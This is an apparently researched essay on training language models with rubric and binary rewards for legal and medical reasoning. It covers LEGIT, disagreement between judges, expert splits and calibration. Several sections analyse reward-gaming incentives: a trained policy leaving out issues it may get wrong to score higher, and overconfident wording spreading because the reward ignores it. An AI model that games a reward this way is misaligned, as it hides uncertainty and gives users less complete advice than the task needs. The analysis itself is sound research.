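Lee and colleagues wanted only cases whose outcome the law determines. They left out criminal cases, where judges choose sentences from a range. They also left out every judgment containing the Korean term for "compensation for damages", "negligence rate", "liability rate" or "compensation for pain and suffering", which a lawyer had picked as signs of discretion.

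This filter removes many cases where a judge chooses an amount, but it leaves in questions that depend on open-ended standards. One such question, used as an example in the instructions for the study's human graders, is whether an official penalty was excessive when the violations were minor and unintentional. Two courts could agree on all the facts and still disagree on the answer. Hart's "fair rate" is open in the same way. The LEGIT score treats each predicted order as right or wrong, but that does not show that the law required the order the court made.

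### What the lawyers agreed on

Seven licensed Korean lawyers tested whether people could apply the rubrics consistently. They worked in two groups that did not communicate, and each group checked model answers to the same 44 cases, which contained 300 issues. Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was 0.87. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics are "objective and unambiguous to human experts".

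The instructions told the lawyers to mark whether the model "accurately predicts the judge's decision on the specific issue". Two lawyers who thought that the rice cake killed the insured and that the court was wrong would still give credit to an answer that said, as the court did, that choking was not proved. The alpha of 0.87 therefore measures agreement about how to score an answer against one court's reasoning. To measure agreement about the law, the researchers would have had to give the lawyers the facts without the judgment and ask how they would decide each issue. HealthBench's figures for physician agreement have the same limitation.

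Model judges agreed less well with the lawyers. The five GPT and Gemini judges had alphas between 0.62 and 0.74. Gemini 2.0 Flash was generally too lenient, accepting arguments that resembled the court's but were legally different. Gemma-3-27B, which later supplied the training reward, had an alpha of only 0.40.

Splitting the assessment into separate issues made the models more consistent with one another. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an alpha of 0.82 when they scored each issue separately, but 0.26 when they read the whole judgment and gave the answer a single mark from 0 to 10.

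### Training on the LEGIT score

Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with GRPO, using the LEGIT score as the reward. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the final test, so the trained model could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the judge used in training. For comparison, they also gave the untrained model statutes and precedents found by keyword search.

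| Component | Untrained | Untrained, with retrieved law | Trained on the LEGIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order (maximum 5) | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.61 |
| Issues raised (maximum 2) | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Issues decided as the court did (maximum 3) | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Total (maximum 10) | 4.02 | 4.42 | 4.81 |

After training, the model predicted 52 per cent of the orders correctly, up from 36. It raised about 54 per cent of the issues, down from 60, but agreed with the court on roughly 70 per cent of those it raised, up from roughly 56. Retrieved law, in contrast, improved all three measures.

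A lawyer preparing a case needs to know which arguments the other side may raise, including those the court will probably reject. A model that identifies fewer issues could be less useful for that purpose even if it predicts more court orders correctly.

An appendix describes a second run that tests whether scoring the issues was necessary. In this run, a correct order earned 10 points and any other order earned nothing. In both runs, the model also lost 5 points for faults such as repeating itself or switching languages. The outcome-only model reached a LEGIT score of 4.31, compared with the 4.77 that the appendix gives for the model trained on the full score. It was also worse at predicting the order, although that was the only thing its main reward measured. Credit for intermediate issues apparently helped the model find better ways to reach the outcome. The appendix gives no separate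 coverage score for the outcome-only model, so it is unclear whether its reward led to more or fewer omissions.

The team ran each kind of training only once, and another run might not reproduce a fall in coverage as small as 0.12 points. The low agreement between the training judge and the lawyers also makes the cause of the fall harder to identify.

### When leaving out an issue pays

Training reduced coverage even though the LEGIT score never deducts points for raising an issue. The incentive to omit an issue comes from its effect on the final order.

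Suppose a case has five issues, and the policy has a 50% chance of deciding a particular one as the court did. Raising that issue earns 2/5, or 0.4 points, and deciding it as the court did earns another 3/5, or 0.6, so the expected gain from raising it is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 points. A correct order is worth 5 points. If raising the issue lowers the chance of a correct order by more than 0.7/5, or 14 percentage points, the policy scores more on average by leaving it out.

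If the policy has a probability q of matching the court on one of N issues, omitting the issue increases the expected reward when raising it would reduce the chance of a correct order by more than (2 + 3q)/(5N). This threshold falls as the number of issues grows. For an issue with even odds, it is 10 percentage points at the dataset's median of seven issues and 3.5 points at 20 issues.

In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 raised the issue of choking, concluded from the paramedics' notes that the rice cake had caused the death, and predicted that the insurer would have to pay. The prediction was wrong, so o3 lost all 5 points for the order. Lee and colleagues class this as an error of deduction, but the beneficiaries had made the same argument in court. A model that avoided the issue might have guessed the order correctly and scored higher.

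The researchers attribute the fall in coverage to mistakes spreading up the tree. When an issue had narrower issues beneath it and Gemma-3-12B raised none of them, the model decided the broader issue correctly 49 per cent of the time. The rate was 29 per cent when it got at least one narrower issue wrong, and 91 per cent when it got all the ones it raised right. They infer that a trained policy will avoid subtle issues it may get wrong.

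These figures support leaving out a single narrower issue only if the model's chance of matching the court on it is below about one in three. With an even chance, the expected rate for the broader issue would be 60 per cent, halfway between 29 and 91 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the model left the narrower issue out. The figures are also correlations, and the issues that models get wrong may come from cases that are harder overall.

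The incentive is therefore strongest for issues on which the policy predicts that it will disagree with the court. The policy gets some of these issues wrong. On others, the court may have adopted a minority view, or the policy may rate the losing argument as stronger. The LEGIT score does not distinguish between these cases. An answer that raised one of five issues and called it evenly balanced would earn 0.4 points, whereas one that raised the same issue and guessed the outcome at random would earn 0.7 on average.

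### How the choice of judge affects training

LEGIT used one training judge throughout. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with five judges and identical medical rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst judges was therefore about half the improvement from training with the best one.

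Training with some judges also made the model write very long answers. On a smaller test set, 97 per cent of answers from the model trained with one judge reached the length limit, compared with 4 per cent before training. A length penalty, tested with another judge, kept answers short without lowering the score. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in that a judge's interpretation of a rubric can change with the wording of the prompt.

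Liu and colleagues then combined judges in pairs. Averaging two judges' ratings produced a model that scored 0.307, lower than the model trained with the better judge alone. Their best method gives more weight to confident judges. For each answer, it takes the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5, calculates the mean rating and the variance V, and weights the mean by 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5, and the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.67.

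The method also drops answers on which the two judges strongly disagree. For medicine, the team set the maximum gap between ratings at 30 per cent of the scale, or 1.2 points. If the gap is larger, the software replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so the answer does not directly affect training.

With both steps, the model scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 when it was trained with the best single judge. With confidence weighting but no dropping, the same pair of judges gave 0.330. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, but the method with both steps also scored highest when a model from another developer regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the improvement was not statistically significant.

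The best limit was hard to predict. In tests with another pair of judges, dropping about 5 per cent of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330. Dropping 2 per cent lowered it to 0.273, and dropping 14 per cent lowered it to 0.251. There is no obvious reason why dropping so few answers should lower the score so much, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

### What dropping disputed answers removes

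One of the dropped answers addressed whether doctors may override a girl's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric requires a clear statement that they should not, but the answer concluded that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in strictness. In four further training runs, the software dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6 per cent of the dropped answers. In another example, an answer picked the right hormone but left out a process the rubric required. Dropping that answer removes a grading inconsistency and little else. The bone-marrow question is different because it is ethical, and a thoughtful person might reject the rubric's conclusion.

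Suppose the policy writes eight answers to that question. Four agree with the rubric, and both judges give two of these a 5 and the other two a 4. The remaining four defend overriding the refusal, and one judge gives all four a 5 while the other judge gives them all a 2.

| Answers | Ratings from the two judges | Advantage if the ratings are averaged | Advantage if disputed answers are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
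| Two stronger answers that agree with the rubric | 5 and 5 | +1.63 | +1.41 |
| Two weaker answers that agree with the rubric | 4 and 4 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Four answers that disagree with the rubric | 5 and 2 | −0.82 | 0 |

Averaging the ratings makes the dissenting answers less probable. Dropping those answers instead leaves the relative probabilities of the two conclusions roughly unchanged during training, because the positive and negative advantages of the remaining answers cancel out.

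The policy therefore learns nothing about how to defend the dissenting view. A careful argument for overriding the refusal and a careless one both get an advantage of zero, while the arguments for the rubric's conclusion improve. An answer that set out both positions fairly could also be filtered out if the judges disagreed about whether it met the criterion. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter might exclude cases in which only one judge notices a real safety problem.

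Disagreement between judges is also a poor way to find contested questions. Both judges read the same rubric, so even on a question that divides physicians, they may agree that an answer lacks the conclusion the rubric requires. The filter then keeps that answer in the group, and the answer receives a low reward. To find contested questions, developers would need experts' own answers or a judge trained to predict how experts would divide, and the filter uses neither.

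### One rule or fifty-seven

Judges can also disagree about what a written criterion means. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* examines this using a version of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five models judged 5,000 real conversations against 56 rules, and on 20 of the rules they disagreed in more than half of the conversations. In a related paper, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that legal systems manage such ambiguity through institutions such as appeal courts, while AI training has no comparable safeguard.

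A single judge can give contradictory verdicts on the same answer. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) compared judgments of one rule at a time with judgments of a whole set of rules. In one test, a parent had asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The answer said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule. When the rule was one of 57 from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, the judge found no violations.

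When a judge's verdicts on an answer differed, the more lenient one nearly always came when the rule appeared in a larger set. Inconsistency increased with the number of rules for every model tested, including GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the five judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. When shown only a rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B objected to an answer telling a tipsy person to take over from a drunker driver, but it called the same advice safe when shown all 57 rules.

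This matters for the choice between explicit and implicit aggregation, because a judge that checks criteria one at a time may be stricter than the same judge reading the whole rubric. The effect on rubric rewards could be smaller, since the rubrics Gunjal and colleagues describe have only 7 to 20 criteria and Liao and colleagues studied rules of conduct. If the effect carries over to rubrics, a dissenting answer could fail a criterion in a short rubric and pass the same criterion in a long one, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its argument.

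Training the judge and writing clearer rules both improved consistency, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. On contested questions, though, clearer wording can improve consistency by excluding one of the conclusions. "States that the refusal should not be overridden" is easier to apply consistently for this reason than "Discusses whether the refusal may be overridden", which allows either conclusion but also allows judges to disagree.

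Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained judges specifically for law in *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*. Their training data covered whether the supplied documents were sufficient to answer the question and whether an answer was complete and legally correct. The trained judges did up to 25.5 percentage points better than general-purpose ones, especially when the documents were insufficient. Such a judge could reward a model for declining to answer when a needed statute is missing. The sales-tax exemption for "books" poses a different problem, because the law would not settle whether recorded novels qualify even if the model had every relevant source.

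## What a binary reward teaches when experts are split

Suppose 100 contract lawyers separately read the file on Tom's Sunday contract, and 70 say the contract is valid while 30 say it is not. A developer who wants to use this question for training with a binary reward must decide what to put in the answer key.

### The best policy for a 70–30 split

One option is to pick one of the 100 lawyers at random and store that lawyer's answer. Suppose the policy says yes with probability x and no otherwise. The policy and the lawyer both say yes with probability 0.7x, and both say no with probability 0.3(1 − x). The expected reward is therefore

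0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This is highest at x = 1, so the best policy always says yes, which earns 0.7 on average. A policy that copied the lawyers' split and said yes 70 per cent of the time would earn only 0.58.

The developer could instead store the majority's answer. The expected reward is then x, and the best policy again always says yes. With a randomly drawn key, if a share s of the lawyers says yes, the expected reward is (1 − s) + (2s − 1)x, which rises with x whenever s is above one half. The best policy is therefore the same for a split of 51 to 49 as for a split of 99 to 1, although training will reach it much more slowly at 51 to 49.

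GRPO pushes in the same direction. If the policy says yes with probability x, then in a large group of outputs the average advantage is 0.4√((1 − x)/x) for a yes and −0.4√(x/(1 − x)) for a no. A policy that matches the lawyers' split by saying yes 70 per cent of the time has average advantages of +0.26 for yes and −0.61 for no, so training moves it away from that split and towards yes.

These averages apply to a dataset with many similar questions, where the policy cannot tell which lawyer supplied which answer. If training repeats the same question with the same stored answer, the policy can memorise that answer. On about 30 per cent of such questions, it would learn to give the minority's answer every time.

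The penalty for moving away from the reference model can also keep the policy from reaching x = 1. If training maximises the expected reward minus β times this penalty, the policy's final odds of saying yes are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.4/β). With a reference model that says yes half the time and a β of 0.1, the policy ends up saying yes 98 per cent of the time. A β of 0.47 would give 70 per cent from the same starting point, but 84 per cent if the reference model already said yes 70 per cent of the time. Some developers leave the penalty out, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did.

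### Stated confidence does not affect the reward

If the policy also has to state its confidence, the verifier doesn't score that number, so a yes earns 0.7 on average whether the stated confidence is 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99. Fan and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective discourages a confident error.

A binary reward also neither favours nor penalises false certainty. An output that concludes "yes" after explaining that 30 lawyers in 100 would disagree earns the same reward as one that calls the contract's validity beyond doubt.

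Confidence can still rise as a side effect, because standard GRPO gives every word of an output the same advantage. Suppose that early in training, 80 per cent of the policy's emphatic outputs and 60 per cent of its hesitant ones answer yes. The emphatic outputs then receive an average reward of 0.62 and the hesitant ones 0.54, so emphatic wording becomes more common even though the verifier ignores it. If the hesitant outputs had answered yes more often, hesitant wording would have spread instead. Once every output answers yes, the difference in reward disappears, but nothing reverses the change in wording. Including the Brier score in the reward would correct this, because a stated confidence of 0.7 would then score best against the randomly drawn key.

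GRPO can also distort stated probabilities when the reward does depend on them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a simple simulated model to predict outcomes that were partly random, as a randomly drawn key is. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. For every type of question where the true probability was above one half, the model learned to state 0.99, the highest value available. They traced this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the model was well calibrated without that step. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the division can also flatten probabilities or shift them between answers.

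### Why "the point is contested" earns nothing

A careful lawyer might tell Tom that the point is contested. If the answer key allows only "yes" or "no", this answer always gets a reward of 0. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, of which five are "yes", two are "no" and one is that the point is contested.

| Final answer | Number of outputs | Advantage if the key is "yes" | Advantage if the key is "no" | Average with a randomly drawn key |
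|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | +0.37 |
| No | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Contested | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.08 |

The answer "contested" gets a lower average reward than "no" because it is marked wrong under both answer keys, although it is the only answer that describes legal opinion correctly.

An answer key can store more than a single correct option. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for routing court communications in a public legal office, in which the stored target can be one option, a set of acceptable options or a probability distribution. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses the annotators' distribution of answers as the target for crowd-labelled questions. The developer of Tom's question could likewise store a set of acceptable answers that includes "contested".

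That would help only if the policy sometimes writes "contested", since otherwise it never receives the reward for that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a stored answer affects training only if the policy can produce an output that matches it.

Accepting several answers may not preserve them all, either. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses an idealised version of GRPO with several correct answers and shows that the correct answer that starts out most probable eventually takes over. If the key accepted both "yes" and "contested", a policy that initially preferred "yes" could still end up giving only that answer. A real training run might keep some variety, because a group in which every answer is correct has no effect on the policy.

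### When abstaining pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument about abstaining. Under binary grading, a guess has some chance of earning 1, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so a test-taker who wants the highest score should never abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed used this grading scheme.

They propose awarding 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The question itself would state the threshold t. The expected score for answering with confidence p is

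p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which fits a threshold of two-thirds.) An answer with a confidence of 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. For Tom's contract with a randomly drawn key, the right confidence is 0.7.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "yes" | Better choice |
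|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

The penalty works here because the answer key varies with the lawyer who supplied it. If the developer stores the majority's answer, "yes" is never marked wrong. For a policy that is 95 per cent confident which side has the majority, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points even at a threshold of 0.9, so it would answer. No penalty for errors can restore the split, because storing only the majority's answer removes it from the training data.

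Abstaining is also a poor way to report a disagreement. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, study abstention on factual questions with verifiable answers, where "I don't know" means that the model would probably get the answer wrong. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives three reasons why an answer may be impossible to determine: missing information, a small model's limited ability and an ambiguity that needs clarifying. Disagreement among experts is different, because a policy could know exactly how the 100 lawyers divide, and "I don't know" would hide this from Tom.

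### What happens when a right answer exists

Researchers usually treat a key that is sometimes wrong as a noisy measurement of the truth. Suppose Tom's contract has a right answer, and the key matches it with probability a, whether that answer is yes or no. Gupta and Joshi's two error rates are then both 1 − a, so the usable signal J is 2a − 1. If "yes" is right and the key comes from a randomly chosen lawyer, a is 0.7 and the signal is 0.4, which is also the coefficient of x in the expected reward.

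Rad and colleagues derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no direction. A noisy key with a positive J therefore slows learning but leads to the same final policy as a perfect one. In experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, the direction of learning also changed at J = 0.

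Training runs are limited in length, so slower learning can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Lv and colleagues reversed 40 per cent of the rewards (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025). This left a signal of 0.2, and the model still learned well. When they reversed half the rewards, the signal fell to 0 and training failed.

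In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute claims that models can learn almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. They re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least 16 per cent were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. After they removed the right answers, a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on clean data.

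The wrong labels in that study were a model's own mistakes, so they depended on the question. The policy reproduced them easily, and its average reward was 149 per cent higher than on clean data. Errors in a legal answer key could also depend on the question. If the lawyers who write the key all read statutes strictly, for example, they may make the same mistake on every question where a strict reading gives the wrong result.

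### Why "noise" is the wrong description

Calculating a requires knowing which answer is right. The poll of 100 lawyers does not show this, because the same 70–30 split could occur in three situations.

| Status of Tom's contract | Chance that a randomly drawn key is right | Signal (2a − 1) | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is right | 0.7 | +0.4 | Always gives the right answer |
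| "No" is right | 0.3 | −0.4 | Always gives the wrong answer |
| The law supports both answers | Undefined | Undefined | Always gives one of two defensible answers |

The rewards are the same in all three situations, and so is the policy, which always says yes, so the training records cannot show which situation applies. Dworkin would expect one of the first two. Hart would choose the third if the case lies in the penumbra, where the 30 lawyers who said no have not made an error.

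Methods for correcting noise assume that some rewards are wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* treats wrong rewards as random flips, estimates how often they occur and adjusts the training signal. A simple correction subtracts the rate of wrongly accepted answers from the reward and divides the result by J. If a developer treated the 30 lawyers' answers as errors, both error rates would be 0.3 and J would be 0.4. An answer that matched the key would earn (1 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.75, and any other would earn −0.75. On average, "yes" would earn 1 and "no" would earn 0, as if all 100 lawyers had said yes.

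Yang and colleagues use software to correct the labels. It replaces a stored answer with the policy's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and was also the most common in earlier rounds. In mathematics, this raised average scores by 3.6 to 3.9 points across experiments in which 10 to 90 per cent of labels were wrong. On Tom's contract, a policy moving steadily towards "yes" would meet both conditions, so the software would replace a dissenting lawyer's "no" with "yes".

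Careful checking can often resolve real labelling errors. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a dataset of questions translated into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 examples and resolved the only two disagreements they had. But if the 100 lawyers reread Tom's file with equal care, they might well divide 70 to 30 again.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by the verifier from errors in the criteria it applies, and note that a better judge model fixes only the first kind. An answer key that allows only "yes" or "no" on a contested question is an error in the criteria. A verifier could apply that key perfectly and still reject every accurate description of the disagreement.

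### When the majority answer is enough

A developer might reply that clients and courts need an answer, and that the majority's is the best available. This is a good reply when someone has to choose between two actions, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the aim is to agree with as many experts as possible. An office that sorts thousands of files between two teams, and can easily move a misdirected file, is in roughly this position. Always answering yes also treats identical contracts alike, whereas a policy that varied its answers to match the lawyers' split would not.

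For most clients, one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose a company is deciding whether to sign a contract on a Sunday. It will gain £100,000 by signing if the contract is valid and lose £400,000 if it is not. If a single judge will decide, and is as likely to find the contract valid as a lawyer picked at random from the 100, signing will lose the company £50,000 on average (0.7 × £100,000 − 0.3 × £400,000). The company should sign only if the chance of validity is above 80 per cent, which is also the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' formula when the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one. A model that simply answers "yes" could lead the company to sign at an expected loss.

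The right advice also depends on the court. Three such judges, voting independently and deciding by majority, have a 78 per cent chance of upholding the contract, and nine have a 90 per cent chance. The company should therefore refuse to sign if one or three judges will hear the case, but sign if nine will. The answer is "yes" for all three courts, so the company cannot use it to decide whether to sign.

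Courts need a single answer because they have to make an order. A trial judge may have good reason to follow the prevailing view, especially where consistency matters more than settling a difficult point. But the highest court cannot decide a case by counting how many lawyers take each side, and it sometimes rejects the prevailing view, as the Supreme Court did in the dredge case. Its judges need the best argument for each side, and an advocate who wants Tom's contract declared invalid needs the argument for "no". As training makes "no" rarer, the policy writes fewer arguments for it, so there are fewer for the reward to improve.

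## Measured effects of training on confidence and disagreement

A binary reward does not score stated confidence, so researchers need experiments to find out whether confidence rises during training. Most of these experiments use mathematics, but others test whether reasoning models can predict how people will divide over a question, or whether training on mathematics and code changes how a model handles questions from other fields.

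### Confidence during GRPO

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a large set of competition problems. They switched off its long-reasoning mode and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sampling eight times. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less between answers, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

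The rise in confidence would be justified if accuracy had risen as much. To check, the team sorted the answers into bands by confidence and measured how far confidence exceeded accuracy in the overconfident bands. This excess, weighted by the number of answers in each band, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Confidence must have been high even for the wrong answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.362, so at least 36 per cent of the answers were wrong. Because average confidence was above 0.98, the wrong answers must have averaged above 0.94, even if every correct answer had full confidence.

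Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which a model can, but need not, maximise by always writing the same correct output. Models were also overconfident before this training. Every model the team tested on two other mathematics competitions had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) above 0.3. The team proposes rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately.

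### Predicting how annotators divide

A model can be confident in its own answer and still predict that other people would reject it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, by Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), tests how well models make such predictions. The models read a social media post or a pair of chatbot answers, along with the guidelines for annotators, the people who label such data. They then estimated what share of the annotators had chosen a given label. Of the five datasets, one covers hate speech, three cover emotions (positive, negative and ambiguous), and one covers which chatbot answer is more helpful.

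The team compared three ways of reasoning:

- an ordinary chat model that answers directly
- the same chat model, told to reason step by step first
- a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, matched to the chat model by size and, in most cases, by base model

They tried each of the three at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without five worked examples. They obtained estimates either by asking directly for the share or by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the replies, which made 60 setups in all. On items that divided the annotators, asking directly gave the better estimate in 98 per cent of comparisons, so the results below use that method.

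Ni and colleagues used two measures of disagreement. The first is the correlation between the model's predicted variance and the annotators' variance, which shows how well the model distinguishes divisive items from uncontroversial ones. If a share p of the annotators chose a label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and highest when they split evenly. The second measure is the average difference between the predicted share and the actual one. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If 20 per cent of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 80 per cent, the variances match exactly but the shares differ by 0.6.

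For each dataset, the team drew 1,000 items at random and another 200 on which the annotators were closely divided. On the divided items, the minority included at least two annotators and made up between a third and a half of the group. Each percentage below comes from 50 comparisons.

| What the model had to predict | Items | Reasoning model beat its chat counterpart | Step-by-step prompting beat direct answers |
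|---|---|---|---|
| Which items divide people (variance correlation) | Random | 40% | 64% |
| The share choosing a label | Random | 62% | 72% |
| The share choosing a label | Divided | 18% | 70% |
| The majority's label | Random | 36% | 66% |

The reasoning models did worst on the divided items, where they won only 18 per cent of the comparisons. Ordinary step-by-step prompting helped the chat models on the same items, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer did not reliably help.

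The low figure is only limited evidence of whether a model can recognise contested items. On the divided items, the true share always lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that answered "50 per cent" every time would never be off by more than 0.17, which would beat nearly all of the language models' results. A model does well on these items mainly by predicting a close split. The first row of the table is a better guide to whether a model can pick out the contested items, and there the difference between reasoning and chat models was not statistically significant.

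Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and its chat model, V3, gave very different estimates. In 85 per cent of them, R1's response assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3's accounted for their different backgrounds. For example, R1 did not classify "the left" as a protected group in a post attacking it, whereas V3 wrote that people on the left might find the post offensive. A model that applied R1's assumption to law might answer as if every competent lawyer would read a statute the same way.

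Models can learn to predict how annotators will split when they are trained on data that records those splits. The team trained ModernBERT, which is far smaller than the language models tested, on the share of annotators who chose each label, using at most 2,000 items from each source. On the items that divided annotators, ModernBERT beat every language model's best result in four of the five datasets.

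### Whether reinforcement learning caused the difference

Ni and colleagues suggest that optimising for single, checkable answers may harm a model's ability to represent several debatable ones. However, the 18 per cent figure comes from a demanding comparison. Each reasoning model had to beat the better of its counterpart's two results, with and without step-by-step prompting, and the published scores show that this happened in 9 of 50 comparisons. The reasoning models won 11 of 50 against step-by-step prompting alone and about half against direct answers alone.

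Most of these reasoning models had not been through reinforcement learning either. DeepSeek trained R1 that way, but it made the four smaller models by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports no reinforcement learning stage for them. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists distilled R1 models as the starting points to which other developers later applied reinforcement learning.

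The distilled models account for nearly all the losses. They won 4 of their 40 comparisons on divided items, while R1 won 5 of 10 against the better of V3's two results and 6 of 10 against V3 with step-by-step prompting. If the distilled models had inherited a weakness that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning, R1 should show it too. Ten comparisons between one pair of models are too few to show that reinforcement learning is harmless, but they give little support to the claim that it caused the losses.

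The 8-billion-parameter chat model is also a doubtful control. It was Tulu 3.1, which may itself have been trained on verifiable rewards, since the developers of its predecessor coined the name RLVR.

The annotators were not legal experts, and none of the items was a legal question. People may call a post hateful or harmless based on their own experience, without having to justify the label, whereas the lawyers who disagree about Tom's contract would argue from statutes and precedents. A model that is poor at predicting offence could be better or worse at predicting legal argument.

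### Better calibration in reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with both earlier results. It compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same foundations, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered trivia, mathematics and other exam questions from six datasets, and rated their confidence using one of ten bands. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

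Calibration improved with almost no gain in accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the chat model Qwen2.5 answered 72 per cent correctly and a version distilled from R1 answered 73 per cent correctly. The distilled version's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 put more than 80 per cent of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while the distilled version used a wider range, though it still rarely went below 55 per cent.

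Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain in calibration to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. When they cut the passages in which the distilled model explored alternatives or changed course, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. They then showed chat models three examples of this exploratory reasoning, without further training. For one of these models, GLM-4, calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

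Yoon's result and the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence can both be true because Ma and colleagues followed one model through GRPO with its long-reasoning mode off, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared finished models that reasoned at length. Training could raise a model's confidence, while reasoning at length before answering brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. Damani and colleagues observed something similar on a smaller scale. When they prompted a model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

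Yoon's result is also compatible with Ni's, because calibration is measured against an answer key, while Ni's measures concern what other people think. Yoon's questions each have a single accepted answer, and one of the six sets deliberately excludes ambiguous questions. A model could do well on all six sets and still fail to warn Tom that 30 lawyers in 100 think his contract is invalid.

### Accuracy outside mathematics and code

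Few legal models learn from legal rewards alone, so it matters whether the effects of training on mathematics carry over to law. Hu and colleagues compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. The 16 tests included LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and two medical tests, MedQA and PubMedQA. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on tasks like those in training and fell by 3.19 points on the rest.

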